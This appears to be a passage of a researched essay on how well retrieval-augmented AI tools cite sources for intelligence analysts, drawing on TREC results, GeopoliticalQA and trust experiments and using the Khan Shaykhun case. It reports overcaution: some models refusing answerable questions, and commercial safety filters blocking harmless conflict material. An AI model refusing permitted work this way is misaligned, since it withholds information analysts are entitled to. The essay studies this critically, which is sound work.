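An American experiment comes closer to testing the value of original documents. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 23 intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security one of two versions of READIT, an experimental tool that groups and summarises documents. Twelve analysts could read only the summaries. The other eleven could also open the original documents, and had one extra chart, more interactive features and a page explaining how the tool worked. The researchers designed this fuller version using a checklist based on ICD 203, the American standards for analysis.

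The analysts had about an hour to uncover a terrorist threat in a fictional city and write a 250-word report. Some of the documents were false leads. Analysts with the fuller version of the tool rated it as more credible (5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.44 for the basic one) and less risky to use. But their reports were no better. Four researchers scored each report against the true solution, and the average was 2.82 with the fuller version and 3.33 with the basic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.505).

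The study had too few analysts to rule out that the original documents helped or did harm. Several features changed at once, and Salehi and colleagues suspect that some analysts misread the extra chart, which showed groups of documents as bubbles. Those misreadings may have cancelled out a benefit from the documents. READIT also didn't answer questions, so analysts had no generated answers to check against a passage. Still, the result is a reason not to treat analysts' approval of a tool as evidence that they work better with it.

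No later controlled trial of a question-answering tool with working intelligence analysts appears to be public. The nearest recent study is a Brazilian pilot with four air force image analysts. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a tool that answers questions from military manuals, cites its sources and runs without an internet connection. The tool and the analysts separately took the same ten-question test on a manual about radars and antennas, which the analysts could consult. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the tool took 7.1 minutes and the analysts averaged 26.5 minutes.

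The analysts never used the tool, so the pilot can't show whether it would have helped them. Dantas and colleagues present their figures as a baseline for a planned comparison of analysts working with and without the tool. The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, so there is at least some effort that a tool could reduce.

Larger trials with analysts are possible. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or AI-generated. Each analyst took part in more than one condition, which reduces the effect of differences between people. Similarly, in a study of source passages, each analyst could answer some questions with passages and others without.

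In January 2023, IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, announced a larger project in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023). The programme was to run for nearly four years and build AI that points analysts to evidence they have overlooked and to weaknesses in their reasoning. A separate team was to test whether analysts produce better reports with it. IARPA doesn't appear to have published the results.

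## How often does the cited passage support the answer?

Nitzl and colleagues don't report how often deepCOM's passages supported its answers. For other tools, researchers have found rates from below 10 percent to above 90 percent. The rates vary with both the tool and who decides what counts as support.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Most studies report citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of an answer's sentences that have a supporting citation. Precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to.

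Suppose a tool writes four sentences about an airfield and adds five citations. The first sentence has two citations, and both passages support it. The second and third sentences each have one citation, and the cited passage supports the sentence in both cases. The fourth sentence says that fighter jets have returned, but cites a passage about radars.

citation recall = supported sentences / all sentences = 3 / 4 = 75%

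citation precision = supporting citations / all citations = 4 / 5 = 80%

If the tool left out the citation to the radar passage, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would stay at 75 percent. A tool that cites only when the match is obvious can therefore have high precision and still leave the analyst to find sources for much of the answer.

A passage often supports only part of a sentence. In TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track, Upadhyay and colleagues give one point for full support, half a point for partial support and none otherwise. If the passage for the third sentence confirmed the date of a landing but not the type of aircraft, recall would drop to 2.5 / 4, or 62.5 percent, and precision to 3.5 / 5, or 70 percent.

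Upadhyay and colleagues took the two measures from Liu, Zhang and Liang, who audited four search engines that write answers in 2023. In that audit, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about three-quarters of the citations supported their sentence. Those search engines ran on models that are long out of date.

Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct or complete. A tool that answered every question with one trivial sentence and cited a passage that supported it would score 100 percent on both.

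### Human judges at TREC

For 17 requests in the 2025 track, NIST's assessors compared the answers with their sources, sentence by sentence. They scored 55 submissions, each containing one system's answers. The best submission scored 0.84 out of 1 on both measures, while the middle one scored 0.41 on recall.

The best-supported submission included only 6 percent of the facts that the assessors considered essential. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it may have copied much of its text, which would make the text easy to support. Of the 20 submissions that people also checked for content, the most complete included 39 percent of the essential facts, but its recall for support was only 0.36.

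The track's rules probably lower the scores. Assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence, so a sentence with a poor first citation and a good second one counted as unsupported. The requests were also broad. In an answer about sport and society, one sentence said that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that racial inequality remains a concern. The cited passage covered Robinson and the integration of baseball but not all of the rest, so the sentence was judged partly supported. An analyst who asks which missile hit an airfield needs a much narrower sentence, which one passage is more likely to cover.

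A second TREC track from 2025 is closer to intelligence work, although its sources were news articles. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that wrote short English reports from about four million articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Assessors who could read the language of each article checked whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The cited articles supported 64 percent of sentences in the best submission, and 43 percent in the median of the 47 submissions that drew on all four languages.

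RAGTIME strictly requires every cited article to support the whole sentence on its own. A sentence that correctly combines two reports and cites both therefore fails. Because of an assignment error, the assessors never saw about a third of the sentence-article pairs. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, judged those pairs instead. Its judgments also seem to have been strict, so a fully human check might have given higher scores.

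Lawrie and colleagues' mostly human scores don't support their conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem, as long as systems include reasonable checks. Their automatic scores fit that conclusion much better, since a judge built on the model Llama 3 70B passed 93 percent of the sentences in the same best submission. The researchers planned to repeat the track in 2026 with Spanish articles instead of Arabic ones, but no results from TREC 2026 appear to be public yet.

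### Who decides what counts as support?

Having people read thousands of passages is expensive, so most researchers use another language model to judge whether the passages support the answers. The table compares human and model scores for the same TREC submissions. The scores are recall for the RAG track and the share of supported sentences for RAGTIME.

| Submission | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
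| RAG track, best supported | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| RAG track, middle | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| RAGTIME, best supported | 0.64 (partly filled in by a model) | 0.93 |
| RAGTIME, middle | 0.43 (partly filled in by a model) | 0.77 |

The model judges ranked the submissions in roughly the same order as people did, so a developer can use a model judge to tell which of two versions of a tool is better. But the judge's score of 0.68 for the middle submission is much higher than that submission's share of supported sentences.

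People and models also disagree on individual sentences. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o and human assessors chose the same label out of three 56 percent of the time when the assessors started from scratch. Agreement rose to 72 percent when the assessors edited the model's labels. Some of that increase may come from people accepting a label they would not have chosen.

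Even two careless judges will often agree by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each call 80 percent of citations supported. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, they are only 12 percentage points above chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

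*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a paper about a university policy assistant for students, shows how an average can hide such disagreement. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored how well the answers kept to the retrieved passages. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, but they did not agree very well on individual answers (kappa was only 0.40). On whether the answers were correct, kappa was 0.14 and GPT-5.4 gave clearly higher scores than the human raters.

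Choosing a stronger judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model judges on a deliberately hard set, in which sources supported only 18 percent of the claims. The judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge approves unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest and GPT-OSS 120B, the RAG track's model judge, scored lowest, but the differences were within the margin of error.

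A majority vote among several judge models doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). If each judge applies its own threshold for support, the vote is still not tied to any known right answer. The paper recommends checking the judges against reliable labels and estimating the remaining error. Farzi et al. (2026) offer a resource for testing judges on cited answers from TREC 2025. An intelligence service could test judges on a few hundred of its own answers, labelled by analysts.

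### GeopoliticalQA's answer test

In the TREC results, a sentence can lack support because the search missed the right passage or because the model misused it. To test the model alone, Solopova and colleagues gave six open-weight models, which anyone can download, the right passages for 250 GeopoliticalQA questions. Llama-3.3-70B did best overall, but many of its answers were flawed:

| Type of question | Flawed answers |
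|---|---|
| Factual | 28% |
| Comparative | 38% |
| Inferential | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | 70% |

Given the mix of questions, about a third of all the tool's answers were flawed, meaning they scored below 3 on a scale where 3 was excellent, 2 was acceptable but flawed and 1 was poor. An answer that left out a small detail could therefore be counted together with one that invented a casualty figure.

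Serious failures were less common. Nine percent of the answers got the lowest mark for faithfulness, which measures how well an answer keeps to the passages, because they contained unsupported facts or figures. Seven percent got the lowest mark for correctness because they were incomplete or incorrect. For an analyst, these percentages are probably more informative than the 28 to 70 percent in the table.

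GPT-5.4 did the scoring. When Solopova and colleagues tested it on the original question-answer pairs, it gave the same score as two human annotators in 80 and 75 percent of cases, and the same as a third, stricter annotator in 63 percent. The annotators also often disagreed with each other (average kappa 0.24), mostly about whether an item was good or merely acceptable. The flawed rates depend on that boundary, so a slightly more lenient judge could have produced much lower rates.

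The figure for risk-oriented questions is especially uncertain because the sample, which kept the proportions of the full collection, contained only ten or eleven of them. A model that gave flawed answers 50 percent of the time would still give seven or more flawed answers to ten questions about one time in six. The general pattern is more plausible, because a factual answer can stay close to the wording of a passage, while an inference has to go beyond it. The deepCOM experiment also found the clearest gains on short factual questions.

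An answer can match the expected one without keeping fully to the passages. The two Qwen models in the test scored highest for correctness, at 2.66 and 2.67 out of 3, but near the bottom for faithfulness, at 2.46 and 2.48. They may have added true information that the passages didn't contain. An analyst couldn't confirm such additions from the passages.

Solopova and colleagues scored the answers but not the citations, so an answer could get full marks and still cite the wrong passage. They also didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably have done better. But the models they tested already had the right passages, so the results show that good search alone doesn't guarantee a supported answer.

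### Newer models on the open web

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including several leading ones from early 2026. The models researched 130 questions on the web and wrote reports with links. Software then opened each link, and a model judged whether the page was about the right subject and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

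| Model | Link works | Page on the right subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Almost every link worked, and most led to a page on the right subject, but the page often didn't support the claim. A reader who opened a link and saw the expected topic would have had little reason for suspicion, so glancing at the headline is close to useless for checking a citation.

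Citations also supported the claims less often as the models searched more. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claim fell from 79 percent when it could make only two search calls to 17 percent at 150 calls. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine too many. An analyst who asks one question and gets an answer from a few passages is closer to the two-call setting, so the figures near 80 percent are probably more relevant.

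The scoring may have made the models look worse than they were. When several sentences came before a citation, the software applied the citation to all of them. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the earlier ones would then count as unsupported claims. The judge also failed claims when it was uncertain, and the researchers had reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

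Other tests of web research give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises two. In DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks from 2025, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In DRACO, which has 100 tasks based on real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality. The systems in DRBench were mostly older than those that Onweller and colleagues tested, so progress in models can't explain DRBench's higher figures. The tasks and scoring rules must account for much of the difference.

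DRACO also allows a limited comparison with law and medicine, two of its ten fields. Its scoring rules deduct the most for errors in those two, where a wrong citation can do real harm. An intelligence service would have reason to weight its own tests similarly, deducting more for a wrong target location than for a wrong publication date.

None of these web tests measures a tool that searches a fixed collection of classified reports. Broken links and changing web pages would matter less for such a tool, but untidy text, abbreviations and near-duplicate reports could matter more.

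### A supporting passage that the model didn't use

Abbas and colleagues found that models sometimes answer from what they learned in training and still cite a passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote.

Post-rationalisation is when a model looks for a passage to fit an answer it already has. The match may be superficial. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin", search only for that word, and cite a passage about the city's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer.

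To test whether a model cites the passages it used, researchers had Command R+, a 2024 model built for answering with citations, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They took a phrase of a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The added phrase contained no useful information, so a model that cites what it used should have ignored it. When the phrase was added to a random passage, the model cited that passage 12 percent of the time. The rate was 57 percent for relevant passages the model had not previously cited and 55 percent for passages it had already cited for something else.

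The 55 percent figure is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those passages again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted what happens without the added words:

effect of the added words = share citing the passage with them − share citing it without them

For passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the first share was 84 percent on one set of questions. The second share was 100 percent by definition, so the effect was −16 points. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the second share was zero, and the effect was 14 percent (52 / 371). It was 9 and 15 percent on two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3 percent on one based on other web pages.

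In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

Khan and Bhuyan's rates are much lower than the 57 percent for Command R+, but the two tests differ in more than the model. Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, which may have led it to match passages to finished sentences. Khan and Bhuyan also admit that, because the words they added put part of the answer in the passage, a model instructed to answer from the passages might simply have been following its instructions. They didn't check individual cases to see how often this happened.

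Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the same model that other developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better at citing the passages it used, and one was slightly worse. The rewards depended on the answer and, in one version, on the search steps, so a wrong citation didn't reduce them.

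### Does it matter to an analyst?

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that if models choose citations by superficial matching, current tools offer only "an illusion of verifiability". The paper investigates what causes a model's citations by changing parts of its internal activity and observing whether the citations change. This is useful for understanding the model, but an analyst doesn't need it to verify a claim, because the passage is evidence for the claim however the model produced the answer.

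An analyst who reads the passage and relies on it can cite it under ICD 206, even if the model drew its answer from its training data. People do something similar when they remember a fact and then look up a report to cite for it.

Khan and Bhuyan object that a reader who finds the answer's wording in a cited passage will be reassured, even though the answer came from somewhere else. This is a danger for readers who only look for matching words. A careful reader would notice, for example, that the plot of a cartoon doesn't show who acted in a film, and would reject the citation.

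When the retrieved passages disagree, a cited passage can support an answer that is out of date. Suppose a search returns eight passages about a brigade. Seven older ones name its former commander, and the newest names his successor. A model that learned the former commander's name in training may answer with it and cite one of the seven. The passage fully supports the sentence, so citation recall and precision are both 100 percent, even though the answer is wrong. An analyst who opens only the cited passage won't discover this. The tool could reduce the risk by also showing the retrieved passages that the model didn't cite, with their dates.

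Past results on well-known events may overstate how well a tool will work on new reports. The model may answer many questions about those events from its training and find passages that agree, which makes its citations look excellent. It has no such knowledge of events that happened after its training, and what it learned earlier may now be wrong. A service should therefore measure support on reports newer than the model, including some that contradict what was true before.

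## Which errors stay hidden when the cited passage is real?

An analyst can open a cited passage, confirm that it supports the answer, and still believe something false. The source may be wrong or dishonest, or the search may have missed a report that contradicts it. Sometimes the documents contain no answer, or the answer is a judgement that nobody has written down. Some analysts can't read the source because they lack clearance or don't know the language.

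### False statements, faithfully repeated

The day after the gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia's defence ministry blamed the rebels. *Syrian aviation airstrike in Idlib targeted chemical arms lab*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that Syrian aircraft had struck a rebel arms store containing workshops for chemical munitions. He called this information "completely unbiased and true".

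Suppose an analyst asks a tool what the Syrian air force hit, and it answers "a rebel chemical weapons workshop" and shows the TASS report underneath. The passage is genuine and supports the answer, which is still wrong. In October 2017, investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW, the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, found Syria responsible for the sarin, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017).

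American statements need the same care. Both of deepCOM's passages about the Tomahawks would support "Al Shayrat" as the starting point of the gas attack. But UN News reports that the investigators couldn't establish with certainty that the aircraft had taken off there, or what type it was. An analyst who relied on the two passages in April might have been more certain than the investigators were in October.

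The easiest remedy is to name the speaker in the answer. "Russia's defence ministry said that the strike hit a rebel workshop" is correct whether or not the workshop existed. For GeopoliticalQA, Solopova and colleagues similarly required the model that wrote the questions to present claims from "narrative" sources as reported, not as fact.

The tool can also show the source's quality beside the passage. Solopova and colleagues kept publishers with known biases in their collection and recorded each one's bias. A tool for analysts could display such a note with a source descriptor. Many tools don't do this yet. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project of the NSA's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, starts from the problem that current RAG tools often can't assess how uncertain their sources are or make that uncertainty clear to users.

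Someone has to write these notes and keep them up to date, and a general rating is a poor guide to any one claim. Human Rights Watch (2017) examined the Russian account itself a day after the ministry published it. The spokesman had said that militants in Iraq used chemical weapons from the same store, and that militants in Aleppo used similar ones. But Islamic State had used the weapons in Iraq, and it didn't control Khan Shaykhun. Its weapons had also caused painful burns, which the Khan Shaykhun victims didn't have. In Aleppo, Russia had reported chlorine, which doesn't cause the pinpoint pupils seen in Khan Shaykhun. Making this argument takes some knowledge of chemical weapons, which a reliability rating for TASS can't replace.

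Removing unreliable sources from the collection would be a mistake. For example, the commander in the deepCOM experiment asked how Russia and Syria said the gas got out, and TASS is a good source for their account.

### Several citations, one origin

The 50 deepCOM articles included reports from two Russian agencies, TASS and RIA Novosti, that Syrian aircraft had hit a chemical weapons site. Arab News' *Russia says Syria gas incident caused by rebels' own chemical arsenal* (2017) and The New Arab's *Russia defends Syria strike claiming target was 'terrorist warehouse'* (2017) also reported the claim. An answer that cited all four would look well supported, but all four seem to have the same ministry as their source.

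A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a report like this is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false (an invented figure), and the analyst starts with even odds:

four independent reports: odds = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or 99%

four reports of one statement: odds = 1 × 3 = 3 to 1, or 75%

Investigators at the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism wanted independent sources to corroborate every significant element of a finding. Their *Seventh report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons-United Nations* (2017) says this made it important to identify "circular reporting", where several reports repeat one another or a common source.

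A tool could group its citations by origin and add a label such as "four articles, one statement". Software can easily recognise copied text. About 2.8 percent of the passages in GeopoliticalQA are exact duplicates, mostly standard wording that recurs across reports. Rewritten or translated copies are harder to find, and Solopova and colleagues didn't remove them. Phrases such as "the ministry said" help identify the origin, but journalists sometimes leave them out. One of deepCOM's two passages attributes the claim about Al Shayrat to President Trump, while the other gives no source for it.

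A tool that merges similar reports can also hide genuine corroboration, because two reporters may have spoken to different witnesses and written similar sentences.

### Missing evidence

The deepCOM collection also contained a Spiegel article headlined "One lie and many inconsistencies" about the Russian statement. According to another article, the gas attack happened at about seven in the morning. The Russian ministry had said the Syrian air strike took place between 11.30 and 12.30, so an analyst who saw both times would have realised that the strike came too late to explain the gas.

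The investigators later put the bombing between 6.30 and 7.00, according to *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism*, a Russian International Affairs Council paper by a Russian chemist who is otherwise critical of their work. But a question about what the aircraft hit doesn't mention the time, so a search could easily miss the passage that gives it.

GeopoliticalQA gives some idea of how often a search finds only part of the evidence. The table shows how many of the passages cited in the stored answers were in BM25's top ten results.

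| Type of question | Questions with no cited passage found | Average share of cited passages found |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 7% | 89% |
| Comparative | 6% | 88% |
| Inferential | 6% | 82% |
| Risk-oriented | 4% | 78% |

For risk-oriented questions, BM25 came back empty-handed least often but found the smallest share of the evidence. The stored answers cite 1.55 passages on average. If every answer had cited exactly two, the share of questions for which BM25 found only one of them would be:

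share with one of two passages = 2 × (share with at least one − average share found)

risk-oriented: 2 × (96% − 78%) = 36%

factual: 2 × (93% − 89%) = 8%

These partial successes are harder to notice than complete failures because the analyst sees a relevant passage and has no reason to suspect that another exists. The true shares of passages found are probably lower than those in the table, because the test counts only passages that its own hybrid search had fetched.

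The NSA-led team's trial tool, which searched once per question, could find a flight time but struggled to list every product in a collection. Connections between people can also be hard to find. Suppose one report describes person A renting a warehouse from person B, and another describes B paying person C. If there are too many documents for the model to read at once, it can work through them in batches, but The Next Wave points out that it may miss the link between A and C if the two reports are in different batches.

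A tool can also search again with names it has just found, so the report about A leads to B and then to C. In the study by Wang and colleagues, repeated keyword searches improved the answers but cost much more. Splitting a question into smaller ones seems less promising. When the NSA-led team tried this at TREC in 2024, it didn't improve the ranking of passages. It did slightly better once the software also removed repetitive passages and wrote the answers.

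The tool can run a second search for passages that contradict its answer. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval* (2025) proposes looking for both supporting and opposing evidence when checking scientific claims. In the Syrian case, such a search might have turned up the Spiegel article. It would also give the analyst more to read, and could make a weak account look as good as a strong one. According to The Century Foundation, Russia and Syria dropped the story about the chemical depot after an OPCW report undermined it in June 2017. A search for opposing views could keep returning the depot story for years.

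A tool can also miss newer evidence. In 2017, the Syrian government denied using chemical weapons. In July 2026, the country's new authorities arrested Ahmad Habib Ali, a former colonel they accuse of supervising the production of about 20 sarin bombs, according to *Syria’s Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program* (Jairoudieh, 2026), a report from the state news agency SANA. A tool that finds only the 2017 denial will misstate Syria's current position, so it should at least show the denial's date.

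### When the documents contain no answer

deepCOM answered its two trick questions wrongly because some passage always seemed to fit. A tool that can abstain has to decide whether the passages are sufficient before it answers. The model that writes the answer can make this decision, or the developer can give the question and passages to a second model that does nothing else.

The tool will sometimes refuse a question it could have answered. In the GeopoliticalQA test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14 percent of the questions, mostly without good reason, and Mistral-Nemo, another small model, refused 18 percent. The medium-sized models refused at most 5 percent, and the two Qwen models at most 1 percent. One of the Qwen models has only 8 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

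Solopova and colleagues gave the models the right passages in this test, so nearly every refusal was a mistake, and a model that never refused would have looked perfect. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model abstains when it should. To test that, an intelligence service has to include questions that its documents can't answer.

Even a fairly good tool can produce many mistaken refusals. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions and the documents answer 80 of them. The tool rightly abstains on 16 of the other 20, but also refuses 15 percent of the answerable questions, which is 12:

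share of abstentions that are mistaken = 12 / (12 + 16) = 43%

The tool has prevented 16 wrong answers, but an analyst who told a commander "we have no information on this" after each abstention would be wrong almost half the time. The tool can reduce this risk by showing the closest passages when it abstains, so that the analyst can spot a mistaken abstention, though a hurried reader may then read an answer into a passage that doesn't contain one.

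A tool could also answer with a stated level of confidence instead of simply answering or refusing. *Trusting Sources and Machines* explores how RAG tools might convey the model's confidence in its answers. This would help only if the tool were wrong more often when it expressed low confidence, which a service would have to test.

Safety filters can block an answer regardless of the evidence. Solopova and colleagues ran their own model to create GeopoliticalQA because the filters of commercial services often blocked harmless material about conflicts and humanitarian crises. Military intelligence reports contain a lot of such material. If a filter blocks an answer, the tool should tell the analyst, because the standard abstention message would suggest that the documents don't contain the answer.

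### Judgements that no passage contains

In April 2017, many articles reported who blamed whom for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, but none could establish who was responsible. The investigators later reached their conclusion by combining several findings: Syrian aircraft were close to the town at the time, an aerial bomb most likely made the crater, and the sarin very likely came from a chemical in Syria's original stockpile. None of these findings alone proves that Syria was responsible. The investigators also examined eight possible scenarios, including one in which someone staged the attack to incriminate the government.

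A tool can now cite their published conclusion. Intelligence analysts usually have to make such judgements before anyone has published one. If a tool generates its own judgement and cites the passage about the crater, the citation is relevant but supports only a small part of the answer.

It would be better for the tool to mark the judgement as an inference and link it to every passage it depends on. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, which stores the information from each report as an "evidential dot". A language model combines several of these into a "hypothesis dot", which keeps links to the dots it came from. For one training exercise with 111 reports, the system produced 111 evidential dots and 17 hypotheses. Models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, still reasoned superficially. Current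 models would probably do much better, but it is just as useful with them to separate what a report contains from what the model concludes from it.

Checking such a judgement takes longer, because the analyst has to assess the reasoning as well as the passages. Small doubts about the passages also add up. If a conclusion needs three independent claims to be true, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

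A model could easily add a step that no source contains, as the reports of Colonel Ali's arrest show. According to Jairoudieh, the Syrian ministry linked Ali's bombs to attacks "between 2013 and 2017", and the article doesn't mention Khan Shaykhun. Ynetnews' *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026), based on an agency report of the same arrest, refers to attacks in 2013 and 2017, which more strongly suggests particular attacks. A model asked who made the Khan Shaykhun bomb could answer "Ali" and cite both articles.

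He may have made it, but that is an inference. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that Syrian prosecutors should charge a detainee over chemical weapons only if they can point to a particular attack and have evidence for it. An intelligence report doesn't have to meet the standard of a criminal court, but it should make clear that the link to Khan Shaykhun is the analyst's inference.

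### Passages the analyst can't read

Searching only the documents a user is cleared to open protects secrets, but it can give that user an incomplete answer. Suppose an unclassified report places a brigade in its barracks, and a secret report from the next day describes its departure. An analyst who can't open the secret report gets the old location, supported by a genuine passage, while a colleague who can open it learns that the brigade has left.

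The tool could warn the first analyst that it has left out restricted material, but sometimes the existence of a report is secret. Someone with the right clearance can instead write a version for wider release and describe the source in general terms. This takes time, and the reader has to trust that person's summary. GeopoliticalQA can't show how serious the problem is, because Solopova and colleagues collected only openly accessible reports.

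Language can be as much of a barrier as clearance. Few analysts could read all the French, Russian, Arabic and Persian articles that Nitzl and colleagues collected, and even a good translation can lose important details. In deepCOM's German passage about "dozens" of Tomahawks, the verb form "seien" shows that the writer is reporting what Trump said about the missiles being fired. The next clause uses the ordinary form "war", so the writer is stating as fact that the gas attack started from Al Shayrat. English has no special verb form for reported speech, so a translation can easily lose this distinction.

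The safest remedy is to show the original next to the translation and have a translator compare the two. The UN and OPCW investigators had more than 435 files available only in Arabic, including medical records, interviews, logbooks and videos. They employed their own translators and set up quality controls. An intelligence service can't have a translator check every passage a search returns, but it can for the few on which an important judgement depends. For the rest, the tool could show a second machine translation from a different system. The analyst could then take any sentence on which the two disagree to a translator, though both systems may make the same mistake.

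## Do analysts check the passages?

A source passage can expose a wrong answer only if someone reads it. Nitzl and colleagues didn't report how often the soldiers in the deepCOM experiment read the passages, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with members of the public and officer cadets.

An invented example shows how much reading matters. A tool gives an analyst 40 answers, and 4 are wrong. Reading the passage under a wrong answer exposes the error 80 percent of the time.

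errors left = wrong answers × (1 − share of passages read × share of errors exposed)

every passage read: 4 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 0.8

a quarter of the passages read: 4 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 3.2

If the analyst reads only a quarter of the passages, better passages barely reduce the number of errors left. Raising the share of errors the passages expose from 80 to 90 percent would leave 3.1 errors, while reading half the passages instead of a quarter would leave 2.4.

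The calculation assumes that the analyst picks passages at random. An analyst who could sense which answers were wrong might catch nearly all the errors by reading ten passages. But wrong answers read as fluently as right ones, so an analyst can't count on being able to sense them.

### Trust without checking

People tend to trust an answer more if it has citations, and most don't look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people, none of them as analysts, through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person asked ChatGPT ten questions about anything they liked and got answers of up to three sentences. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

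The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

The citations appeared as small numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see its web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 percent. That figure overstates real checking, since a web address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. deepCOM prints the passage directly under the answer, where it takes less effort to read, so its users may well look at it more often.

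Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Adjusted for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones about 0.13. The direct comparison they report covers only random citations that participants had checked, and participants trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

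People who checked a citation tended to rate that answer lower. Checking may have lowered their trust, but Ding and colleagues think it more likely that people checked because they already had doubts. That would be a problem for an intelligence service, because analysts would rarely check a wrong answer that sounded plausible. Participants who had checked a random citation also didn't rate the chatbot's later answers any lower, though an analyst who finds an irrelevant passage under one answer should be more careful with the next.

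The study didn't record whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

### Do sources help people reject wrong answers?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, controlled which answers were wrong. They recruited 308 American adults through Prolific, who again were not analysts. Each participant got eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

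| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When an answer came without an explanation, showing sources reduced the share of people who accepted a wrong answer from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. Sources also made people more willing to accept a right answer. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. This makes sense because the model also wrote the explanations and could produce a convincing one for either kind of answer.

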